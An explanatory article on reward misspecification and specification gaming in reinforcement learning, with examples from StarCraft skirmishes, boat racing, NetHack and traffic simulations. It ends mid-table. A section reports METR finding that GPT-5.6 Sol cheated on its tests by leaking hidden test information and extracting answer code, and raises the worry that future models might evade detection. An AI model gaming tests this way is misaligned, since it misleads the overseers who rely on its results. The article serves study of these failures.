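# Reward misspecification in reinforcement-learning tactics: overweighted objectives, untested rare cases and misleading averages

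## Rewards, weights and averages

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and over many repetitions learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and video games, control robots and drive simulated cars. Designers can rarely express everything they want as a formula, so they reward something they can compute. A program may become very good at raising that quantity while remaining poor at the intended job. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between what the reward measures and what the designers want.

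OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory tutorial, defines the field's basic terms. The *agent* is the program that acts, and the *environment* is the world it acts in. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may be incomplete, takes an action, and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. In most current systems a neural network computes the policy, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a game or a race, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in it. Many designers also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later.

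Returns vary from one episode to the next, because starting positions differ, opponents differ, and the policy itself may choose partly at random. Training therefore aims at the average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and T is the last step. E is the expected value, the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. The best policy under a given reward has the highest J. The designers of a simulation choose both the rewards in this formula and the mix of situations it averages over. A mistake in either can produce an agent that plays badly despite a high score.

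Both mistakes are easy to make in tactical tasks, where an agent makes a series of decisions among opponents, partners or other traffic, such as which enemy to shoot at, when to overtake or brake, where to place a stone, or whether to pass the ball. Wins and lap times are easy to measure, but the judgement that should produce them is much harder to express as a number. A clever opponent can also influence which situations come up.

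### The proxy and the true objective

The *true objective* is what the designers want from the agent, whether or not they can write it down. The *proxy reward* is the measurable reward they use in its place. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a video recommender. Its engineers might want to improve users' well-being, but they cannot easily measure that, so they count clicks or minutes watched. According to the paper, YouTube overemphasised watch time and harmed user satisfaction.

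*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, means gaining a high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the true objective. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework and earns the mark for right answers without learning anything.

A very small artificial case comes from Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated cleaning robot moves about a floor of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one load at a time, or it can lay a rug over the dirt. The true objective is the number of loads that reach the bin. The proxy is the reading of a cheap sensor, which counts squares without visible dirt and makes no distinction between a clean square and a rug. After 500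 training episodes the robot finished with a sensor count of 23 out of a possible 24, and it had delivered nothing to the bin. (Twenty squares pass the sensor before the robot moves at all, so the 23 is less impressive than it sounds.)

That run used a single fixed layout, and Osei's tallies for it are slightly inconsistent, since a reported gain of two squares from a start of 20 cannot end at 23. A comparison of two hand-written policies over 20 random layouts is firmer evidence. The policy that always hid the dirt scored slightly higher on the sensor, averaging 24.0 against 23.9 for the policy that always carried dirt to the bin. But it delivered nothing, while the other policy delivered an average of 3.6 loads.

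How a reward ranks the two policies matters more than the size of the numbers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking. Doubling every reward in a game changes the scores but not the rankings, so it does no harm. Harm becomes possible once the proxy reward ranks a worse behaviour above a better one.

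### Three kinds of wrong reward

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three kinds and illustrate each with an example from city traffic. They then build nine faulty rewards and train agents on them.

*Misweighting* occurs when the proxy contains the right considerations but gives one of them too much or too little weight. Suppose a city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, which keeps emissions down. If its traffic controller's reward includes both but gives acceleration very little weight, the controller will make journeys slightly faster even when that causes a good deal of extra exhaust.

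Whether a wrong weight changes an agent's choice depends on the size of the error, as a made-up tactical example shows. Suppose that damage to the enemy and damage to oneself should count equally. An aggressive manoeuvre deals 10 points of damage and takes 8, for a true value of 2, while a cautious one deals 6 and takes 2, for a true value of 4. If the designer multiplies own damage by a weight w, the aggressive manoeuvre scores 10 − 8w and the cautious one 6 − 2w, and the two are equal at w = 2/3. With a weight of 0.9, the reward is wrong but the agent still correctly chooses the cautious manoeuvre. With a weight of 0.5, the aggressive manoeuvre scores 6 against 5, and a perfectly trained agent will choose it every time.

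A small weight can also do damage if the agent can collect the reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a model with an intermediate step and a final goal worth a large reward M. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything more. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate step, an agent that maximises its average reward over time does best by staying at that step and never reaching the goal. In the worked example, it collects an average of M/20 there.

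Designers have a practical reason to add such intermediate rewards. When the only reward comes at the end, a beginner may almost never see it, and learning stalls. The remedy is a *shaping reward*, extra reward for intermediate steps. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a soccer agent with a bonus for making contact with the ball: it might learn to touch the ball, let it go and touch it again, with no interest in winning the match. There is a known safeguard. The designer assigns each state s a value Φ(s), the potential, and pays the agent only for changes in it:

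$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If contact with the ball has potential 1 and no contact has potential 0, then (with γ = 1) touching the ball earns 1 and letting go loses 1, so the loop earns nothing overall. Shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, so it cannot repair a wrong underlying reward. Osei's robot is an example, since its training included this kind of shaping.

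In the second traffic case, the city wants short commutes but rewards high average vehicle speed. This is a *wrong measure*, a proxy that uses the wrong quantity to measure a consideration. Pan and colleagues call this ontological misspecification. A few drivers stuck on a side road hardly lower the average speed of a busy highway, but their journeys become very long. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem in a robot arm. Its designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent turned the red block upside down instead.

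A reward has *narrow scope* when it measures the right quantity in only some of the places, times or situations that matter. For example, a city may monitor only its highways because monitoring every road is too expensive. A traffic controller rewarded for keeping the highways clear can then push congestion onto local streets.

All three kinds are open to Goodhart's law, which says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. Exam marks, for example, usually track knowledge until they matter so much that students cheat. In reinforcement learning, the law implies that as training on the proxy proceeds, performance on the true objective first rises, because many early improvements help with both, and then falls.

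Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often true performance falls as a proxy is optimised harder. They generated small artificial worlds, drew a true reward and a series of increasingly distant proxies for each, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. True performance dropped from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. The effect was therefore common but far from universal, though this rate comes from random rewards in toy worlds and can't be used to predict the rate in a combat simulator. The outcome depends partly on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews a result that selecting for the highest proxy scores becomes useless or harmful when the gap between proxy and true goal is occasionally enormous, because the highest scores then tend to be errors.

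### Three faults that look alike

An agent may play badly for any of three reasons, and a spectator would see the same mistake in each case. The written reward may be wrong, so that even the best policy under it is a bad one. The reward may be sound but the training poor, so that the agent never got near the best policy. Or the reward may be sound and the agent well trained in the situations it practised, but some situations hardly came up.

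*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a paper on a classroom tool, gives an unusually clear demonstration on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of +10 for reaching the opposite corner. It loses 0.1 for each ordinary step, and falling into either of two pits ends the episode with a reward of −10. The agent learns by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of every action in every square and corrects the estimate after each step. Because the grid is small, Jueng could calculate the best policy exactly and compare it with the learned one.

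Jueng then edited the pit's reward to +5. The agent ended in a pit in ten training runs out of ten. This looks like reward hacking, and Jueng admits to having first taken it for that. The arithmetic rules it out. The goal is eight steps away and the nearest pit four, and the discount factor γ is 0.95, so the two routes are worth

$$\text{goal: } 0.95^7 \times 10 - 0.60 = 6.38 \qquad \text{pit: } 0.95^3 \times R - 0.285$$

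where R is the pit's reward and the subtracted amounts are the step costs. At R = 5 the pit is worth about 4.0. The goal remains the better choice under the reward as written, and the agent missed it because the pit is closer and ends the episode. The agent kept falling in before it could find the goal, so it never gathered the experience that would have corrected its estimates. It was undertrained, and in a specific way: it had explored too little. A reward of +5 for falling into a pit is still an odd thing to write, and it helped to lead the learner astray, but the best policy under it is the one the designer wants.

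The two routes are worth the same when R = 7.774. Jueng next set the pit's reward to +20. At that reward, the pit is worth 16.86 and the best possible policy is to walk straight into it, which the agent again did in all ten runs. The training worked, but the reward was wrong. Better exploration would fix the agent's behavior at +5 but not at +20.

The two agents differ in *regret*, the gap between what an agent achieved in a situation and what a better policy achieves there. The agent at +5 has a regret of about 2.4 under the written reward, and the agent at +20 has none. The second agent's failure shows up only when its behavior is compared with the true objective.

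The same paper shows poor coverage in an experiment with the original, correct rewards. After 50,000 episodes, the agent's choice matched a best action in 98.5% of squares on average. No run had more than one wrong square, which implies that three of the ten runs had one each. The errors were far from the start, in squares the agent seldom visited. A test that always begins in the usual corner would miss them because the agent's normal route does not pass through those squares. Starting the agent on one of them could reveal the error.

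Usage varies among researchers. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so they would also call a gap in coverage a specification fault. This is reasonable, since a person chose the training situations just as a person chose the reward. But rewriting the reward will not give an agent practice in a position it has never encountered. Jueng's method of diagnosis also does not work for most tactical tasks, because nobody can calculate the exact best policy for a dogfight or a football match. Researchers working on those tasks have to infer the cause of a failure by training for longer, altering the reward or deliberately choosing starting positions.

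### How a better average can belong to a worse agent

A test score is an average too, and it has weights of its own. Suppose that testers put two agents through a long series of simulated engagements. Agent A wins 97% of ordinary engagements and loses every time in one peculiar situation, which makes up 1% of the tests. Agent B wins 95% of the time everywhere, including there. Their overall win rates are

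$$A:\ 0.99 \times 97\% + 0.01 \times 0\% = 96.03\% \qquad B:\ 95\%$$

and A ranks higher. If the peculiar situation really does arise once in a hundred engagements, if nobody can influence when, and if a defeat there costs no more than any other, the ranking is correct and A is the agent to choose.

An opponent changes the first two conditions. Let p be the share of engagements in which the peculiar situation arises. A's win rate is 0.97 × (1 − p), which falls below B's 95% once p exceeds about 2.1%. An opponent who can cause the situation at will sets p to 1 and beats A every time, while B still wins 95% of the time.

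The peculiar situation is an *edge case*, one that is rare in training or testing and in which the agent may behave quite differently from usual. Ordinary training gives A little incentive to fix its weakness there, because raising its win rate in ordinary engagements from 97% to 98% adds 0.99 points to its average, while raising its win rate in the edge case from 0% to 95% adds only 0.95. *Self-play*, which means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, is not guaranteed to fix the weakness either, because A gets no practice in the situation if none of these opponents ever steers into it.

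Some good statistical habits make the problem worse. Murphy passes on a recommendation to report the interquartile mean when comparing results across environments of differing difficulty. This measure reduces noise sensibly by discarding the top and bottom quarters of the results and averaging the rest. But if testers applied it to A's win rates in 100 equally common situations, they would discard the one total failure, and A would score 97% against B's 95%. Small samples can also hide the failure, because a test of 100 random engagements has a 37% chance of not containing the peculiar situation.

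Testers could instead publish a separate win rate for each kind of situation. This would show A's zero, but only if they already knew that the situation existed. They usually look for such situations with an *adversary*, an agent or search procedure built to find cases where a given agent fails.

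## StarCraft skirmishes and other games where the score became the goal

StarCraft II is a strategy game where players gather resources, build armies and fight. Battles often depend on *micromanagement*, the moment-to-moment control of individual soldiers. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned this part of the game into 14 small battles for comparing learning methods. The challenge, SMAC for short, became a standard test of cooperation between learning agents. Its designers have since described two ways their own agents earned rewards without doing what the designers wanted.

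Each soldier on the learning side has its own agent, which sees only its surroundings and can shoot only at enemies within a fixed range. The game's built-in program commands the enemy army using hand-written rules. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat. The true objective, to win as large a share of the battles as possible, is unusually easy to write down.

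### A reward for damage

SMAC offers a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, but only as an option. Because beginners seldom win, the default is a shaping reward, a device that also appears in published driving work. At each step t the whole team receives

$$r_t = D_t + 10\,K_t + 200\,V_t$$

where D_t is the damage the team inflicts in that step, K_t is the number of enemy units it kills, and V_t is 1 if it wins the battle in that step and 0 otherwise. The software then scales the rewards so that the highest possible return in each battle is about 20. Samvelyan and colleagues encouraged everyone to keep this default so that results would be comparable.

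The formula does not count the team's own losses. Victory also carries less relative weight in larger battles, because the bonus stays at 200 whatever the size of the armies. One map sets 27 Marines, the game's basic infantry, against 30. A Marine has 45 hit points, so destroying the whole enemy army earns 1,350 for damage, 300 for kills and 200 for victory, or 1,850 in all. A team that kills 29 Marines and then dies without damaging the last one loses the battle but collects 1,595, or 86% of the maximum. A team that wins four battles in five and inflicts no damage in the fifth averages 1,480, less than a team that always loses with 29 kills. This comparison is extreme, but it shows that the reward depends on damage going along with winning, which it usually does.

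### Shields that grow back

The exploit the designers encountered involved the Protoss, one of the game's three races. Protoss units have energy shields, which an attacker must deplete before it can harm the units themselves. A shield regenerates if its unit isn't hit for a while.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, includes one from Mikayel Samvelyan, the challenge's lead designer. The designers had rewarded agents for reducing a unit's shield points as well as its hit points. The agents shot away a unit's shield and, although they could then have killed the unit, waited for the shield to recover so that they could shoot it away again for more reward. They lost no reward during the recovery, because the designers had not included a penalty for shield points the unit regained.

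In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is a wrong measure. The designers wanted progress towards destroying the enemy, but they measured the total damage inflicted. For most units in the game, the two are almost the same.

A short calculation shows when this kind of farming increases the total reward. D4MARL's documentation page *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)* describes an easy map where three Stalkers (Protoss units that shoot from a distance) fight three Zealots (Protoss units that fight at close quarters), with a limit of 150 steps. Suppose that after 20 steps the Stalkers have removed all three Zealots' shields and left each Zealot with 20 hit points. Killing them now would earn 60 points for damage, 30 for kills and 200 for victory, a total of 290. Suppose also, purely for the example, that the three shields take 30 steps to recover and be shot away again. Each full shield is worth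 50 points, so each round of farming earns 150.

SMAC's designers trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward that arrives 30 steps later is multiplied by 0.99^30, or about 0.74. One round of farming followed by the kill is therefore worth 0.74 × (150 + 290), or about 325. This simplified calculation assumes that each round's damage arrives all at once, as does the reward for the final kill, and it ignores the risk of losing Stalkers while they wait.

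| What the team does | Value under SMAC's reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kills the Zealots at once | 290 | win |
| Farms for one round, then kills them | 325 | win |
| Farms for four rounds, then kills them | 385 | win |
| Farms for four rounds and never kills them | 299 | defeat on time |

Even a team that never finishes the battle scores slightly higher than one that wins immediately. The best of the four plans is to farm almost until the time limit and then win. A team that managed this would have a perfect win rate, so the designers could not detect the farming from the measure they cared about. A team that mistimed the ending would lose battles it had effectively won.

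The same reward formula can be harmful on some maps and not others, depending on details that designers are unlikely to check when writing it. If a round took 42 steps instead of 30, discounting would cancel the gain and the team would do best to finish immediately. The same would be true if only one Zealot were left, because each round would then earn 50 points while delaying a bonus of more than 200.

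A return above the supposed maximum of 20 is an easy warning sign to check for in this example, because that maximum assumes that each shield point can disappear only once. Four rounds of farming followed by a win would give an undiscounted return of about 38.

The designers patched the exploit, and QMIX, the strongest learning method in the original paper, won 97% of battles on a map with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side. An index of the project's code discussions, Ecosyste.ms' *oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests*, lists an open proposal titled "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal". A title is thin evidence, but it suggests that at least one user still found a problem with how the reward handled recovery. Researchers have continued to use the formula. *Shapley Machine* (2025) gives the same rewards for damage, kills and victory, and its four battles include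 one against Zealots.

### Paying for progress only once

*Potential-based shaping* is the general fix for loops of this kind, and it stopped the soccer agent from gaining extra reward by touching the ball repeatedly. It adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from a state s to the next state s′, where Φ is the potential. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that extra reward of this form never changes which policy is best.

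The proof is short. Add up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps, discounting each one in the usual way:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, only −Φ(s_0) remains, which depends solely on where the agent started. All policies therefore receive the same total extra reward, so it can't change how the policies rank.

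For a StarCraft battle, a natural potential is the negative of the enemy's total remaining hit points and shields. Shooting away 50 points of shield raises the potential by 50, and letting the shield recover lowers it by 50, so without discounting the agent gains no net shaping reward from the cycle.

The cancellation is less obvious with discounting, but we can check it with the three Zealots. They have 60 hit points left between them, so the potential is −60. A team that kills them at once earns 60 in shaping. A team that farms for one round first returns to the same potential 30 steps later, earning 60 − 0.74 × 60, or about 15.6, in shaping over that round. The later kill adds 0.74 × 60, or about 44.4, so the total is again 60.

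The bonuses for kills and victory, worth 230 together, are now the only part of the reward that depends on what the team does. Killing the Zealots at once is still worth 290. Farming for one round first is worth 60 + 0.74 × 230, or about 230, and farming for four rounds is worth about 129. A team that never finishes gets 60. The order in the table is now reversed, and every delay reduces the team's reward.

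The potential must be zero at the end of the battle, which looks odd here because a team that runs out of time receives a final reward for Zealots it never killed. If the designer leaves that reward out, the shaping total depends on how the battle ended, and the proof no longer holds.

Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any extra reward without the potential-based form changes the best policy in at least one environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in other environments. SMAC's reward for each kill isn't potential-based, but dead units stay dead, so an agent can't collect it repeatedly for the same unit. It can still bias the agent towards killing one more enemy now over keeping a better chance of victory.

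### Letting the game's own program fight

Shaping was not to blame for the other exploit. Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's designers, recalls in the same collection that the team had trained agents without any shaping and saw the rewards rise. They took this as a sign that the agents were learning to win skirmishes. When they looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the learning software controlled them. Once outside, the units came back under the command of StarCraft II's built-in program, which is a fairly competent fighter. It fought the battle for them and the agents received the reward. (Dharna and colleagues place this after the shield patch, while Foerster speaks of the first experiments.)

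Potential-based shaping would not have fixed this, because it doesn't change which policy is best. Winning was the right thing to reward, but the designers had assumed that the learned policy would do the winning, and nothing in the environment enforced that. They fixed the problem by changing how the software handled the boundary, so that the built-in program could no longer step in. They could instead have penalized the agents for crossing it. Dharna and colleagues classify such cases by the remedy, so they would have called the same behaviour a flaw in the reward if the designers had chosen the penalty.

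Comparing wins with rewards would expose a team that farms shields until time runs out, because its win rate is poor. When a team hands control to a stronger fighter, its win rate rises along with its reward, so people can detect the exploit only by watching the battles or recording which program is issuing the orders.

The published version of SMAC has another precaution against agents relying on the game's built-in behavior. In the ordinary game, an idle unit automatically shoots back when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the learners' units with copies that don't, so that the agents would have to work out their own tactics.

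### Winning without looking

A team may also win by its own actions, under a sensible reward, and still show very little judgement. By 2022, researchers had reported near-perfect win rates on most of SMAC's maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much of this success depended on agents responding to what they observed on the battlefield.

In one experiment, agents received only the number of the current step and their own identity number during training, so they saw no enemies or teammates. Such a policy is *open-loop*, meaning it plays back a sequence of actions without adjusting to what happens. A *closed-loop* policy chooses its actions based on what the agent observes. An open-loop policy should lose badly in a fight that can go many different ways.

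With MAPPO, a widely used learning method, open-loop agents, which could not see the battle, matched ordinary agents on four maps. Three of these were battles between mixed Protoss armies. On two larger infantry battles, including one with 27 Marines against 30, the open-loop agents still won often but did clearly worse than the ordinary ones. The open-loop approach failed entirely with both MAPPO and QMIX on only four maps.

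Each SMAC map starts with the same units in the same places, against a scripted opponent, so the battle unfolds in much the same way each time. The agents can learn one good sequence of moves and repeat it, including difficult moves such as concentrating fire on one enemy after another.

The agents could still get some idea of where the enemy was, however, because Ellis and colleagues did not remove the list SMAC gives each agent of the actions currently open to it. An attack on a particular enemy appears on that list only when the enemy is within range. A second experiment supports the same conclusion without relying on how those agents fought. Ellis and colleagues took trained QMIX teams, hid every feature of the battlefield, and tried to predict the teams' own estimates of future reward from the step number alone. The step number was nearly enough. The typical error was 5 to 10% of the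 average estimate for most of a battle, and about 15% at its worst.

Both results reflect a gap in coverage, as described in the previous section, rather than a wrong reward. The test has the same gap because it uses the same starting positions as training. A 97% win rate on such a map measures performance from one opening position, so it is weak evidence of what the team would do if the enemy started somewhere else.

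Ellis and colleagues therefore built a new version of the benchmark, SMACv2, with three changes. It randomly picks the unit types on each team before every battle. It also randomizes the starting positions, placing the two armies either as mirror images facing each other or with the learners in the middle and enemies on the diagonals around them. Finally, units have the real game's sight and attack ranges, apart from a minimum attack range, whereas the original benchmark gave every unit type the same values.

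The open-loop policy failed on every new map. Agents with normal observations also struggled, winning roughly half their battles when the armies were equal in number and very few when 20 units faced 23.

An optional harder setting, the Extended Partial Observability Challenge, restricts what teammates can see. In its recommended form, only the first agent to spot an enemy can see that enemy for the rest of the battle, so the other agents must infer what their teammate knows from its behavior. Ellis and colleagues also removed the list of available actions for this setting, because agents could use it to work out which enemies were in range.

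None of this changes the reward for damage or solves the problem of rare cases. SMACv2 draws its teams with the same probabilities in training and testing, so a combination of units that is rare in training will also be rare in testing, and performance with it will barely affect the average win rate.

### Boats and dungeons

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case that preceded StarCraft's shields, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and the targets reappear after a while. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to their return. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong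 way, but it never needed to finish the race to score points. Its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

OpenAI had included the game in an internal racing benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect performance in the race, so the same number served as both the reward and the test result. Anyone who looked only at the benchmark would have concluded that the agent raced better than people. In SMAC, the separate win rate gave the designers a chance to notice the problem.

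Dharna and colleagues observe that the agent probably would not have learned to go in circles if the track had no lagoon or the targets were placed a little differently. As with the Zealots, judging the reward requires knowing how the environment behaves. OpenAI suggested adding a small amount of human feedback or letting the agent learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish.

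The 2021 NetHack Challenge produced a less spectacular version of the same failure. NetHack is an old and very difficult dungeon game in which the player must descend through a maze of monsters and traps, find an amulet and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but agents succeed so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for it alone. Researchers commonly reward the game's score instead, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in the competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there repeatedly. They were not exploiting a bug. Killing monsters is part of playing NetHack well, but the score gave the agents too little incentive to move on.

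A later NetHack agent, trained with a reward that researchers derived from a language model, sought out hallucinations inside the game, which made it appear to have succeeded at its task. A hallucinating character in NetHack sees creatures as something else, so a check that relies on the screen display can pass when the thing it is meant to detect isn't there.

### Three scores for one model

Tests of AI systems that write software face the same difficulty, and in a recent case it had a large effect on the headline number. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR usually measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs. METR uses over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes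 and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

The model often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same standard set-up.

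METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

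METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. In the lowest, every task on which the model cheated counts as a failure, although it might have managed some of them honestly. In the highest, finding the answer counts the same as working it out. Because the figures come from a test, they can't establish what in the model's training led it to cheat. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

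METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend for its overall judgement. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if later models showed far less cheating, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

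## Simulations whose rewards were made wrong on purpose

Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, whereas the StarCraft researchers discovered their faulty reward by accident, after their agents had already exploited it. Because Pan and colleagues designed the faults themselves, they knew the true objective in every case and could compare agents that differed only in how capable they were.

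In the traffic task, the policy controls the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers. It observes the position and speed of those cars and of the vehicles directly ahead of and behind each one. In one layout a ramp joins a highway, and in another a road narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. In the epidemic task, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the policy receives test results each day and decides whether to tighten, loosen or keep restrictions, which have five levels. In the glucose task, the policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient every five minutes, based on the last four hours of readings and doses. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

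Pan and colleagues trained each agent on a faulty proxy and then scored it on the true objective. They varied the agents' capability mainly by enlarging the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. They also tried longer training in Riverraid, more precise actions in the traffic simulation and better observations in the epidemic simulation.

### The car that stopped

The clearest failure occurred on the highway ramp, where the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with large networks stopped their car on the ramp and left it there.

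Stopping on the ramp can raise the average speed, and therefore the reward. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 26 metres per second, so the average is 26. If it stops, the other 20 can travel at 30, and the average rises to 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

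As the networks grew, the agent switched abruptly from merging to stopping. Pan and colleagues call this kind of change a *phase transition*, a capability threshold at which an agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. Extrapolating from tests of only the smaller networks would have given little warning of the switch.

A similar jump appeared in the epidemic task when the proxy ignored political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, before intensive-care wards had begun to fill. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but a government that restricts people's lives without visible signs of infection may face public unrest. The larger network's policy counts as a failure here because Pan and colleagues included political cost in the true objective, though many people would still prefer it.

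The glucose task depends even more on whose objective counts as the true one. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true objective was the expected cost of treatment, as a patient with little money might see it. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall. At those prices, the larger network must have used more than 4,200 extra units of insulin for each visit it prevented.

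### Which of the nine did harm

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, and four of those five did so through a phase transition.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | acceleration penalised too little | misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | lane changes penalised too little | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed in place of commute time | wrong measure | yes | yes |
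| Traffic | speed monitored only near the merge | narrow scope | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | health cost penalised too little | misweighting | no | no |
| Epidemic | political cost ignored | wrong measure | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | smooth movement counted too little | misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | wrong measure | no | no |
| Glucose | health risk in place of cost | wrong measure | yes | no |

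Only one of the four misweightings did harm, compared with three of the four wrong measures and the single case of narrow scope. These nine hand-made examples are weak evidence that weights are the safest thing to get wrong, and the classification is partly a matter of choice. Ignoring political cost, for example, is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If we count that case as a misweighting, two out of five did harm.

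Pan and colleagues' own results also cast doubt on one of the rewards listed as harmless in the table. In Riverraid, the true objective was to stay alive while moving smoothly, and the misweighted proxy gave too little importance to smoothness. When they trained an agent on this proxy for longer, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept improving. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the table mainly reflects what happened as the networks grew, whereas this experiment varied the length of training. "No" in the table therefore means that harm did not appear in that comparison, and is little evidence about whether the reward is safe to train on.

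The true reward also tended to fall in the other two experiments when the policy had finer control or better information. In the traffic task, the researchers rounded the policy's chosen accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Agents with finer control earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. In the epidemic task, more random testing gave the policy a better picture of infections, and the true reward tended to fall slightly.

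The harmless wrong measure in Riverraid was what Pan and colleagues call a "pacifist run". They rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the ordinary game score as the true objective. More capable agents shot less but lived much longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints, so the score rose as well. (Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which is a very safe way to avoid shooting anyone.)

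### Why a wrong weight can do nothing or everything

The choice between the two combat manoeuvres changed when a weight crossed 2/3. The same can happen with any *linear* reward, one that multiplies each consideration by a weight and adds the results. Let f₁(π), f₂(π) and so on be the average totals that policy π produces in an episode, such as minutes saved or hard stops. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the policy's expected return is

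$$J_w(\pi) = w_1 f_1(\pi) + w_2 f_2(\pi) + \dots = w \cdot f(\pi)$$

A policy's total reward is the dot product of the weights and the policy's totals for each objective. Changing a weight doesn't alter what any policy does on the road, but it changes how much each total counts relative to the others, which may change which policy scores highest.

Suppose a traffic agent can learn three policies, and the true objective is minutes saved minus the number of hard stops. The designer's reward multiplies the number of hard stops by a weight w, which should be 1.

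| Policy | Minutes saved | Hard stops | Value at w = 1 (true) | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Brisk | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Pushy | 9 | 8 | 1 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

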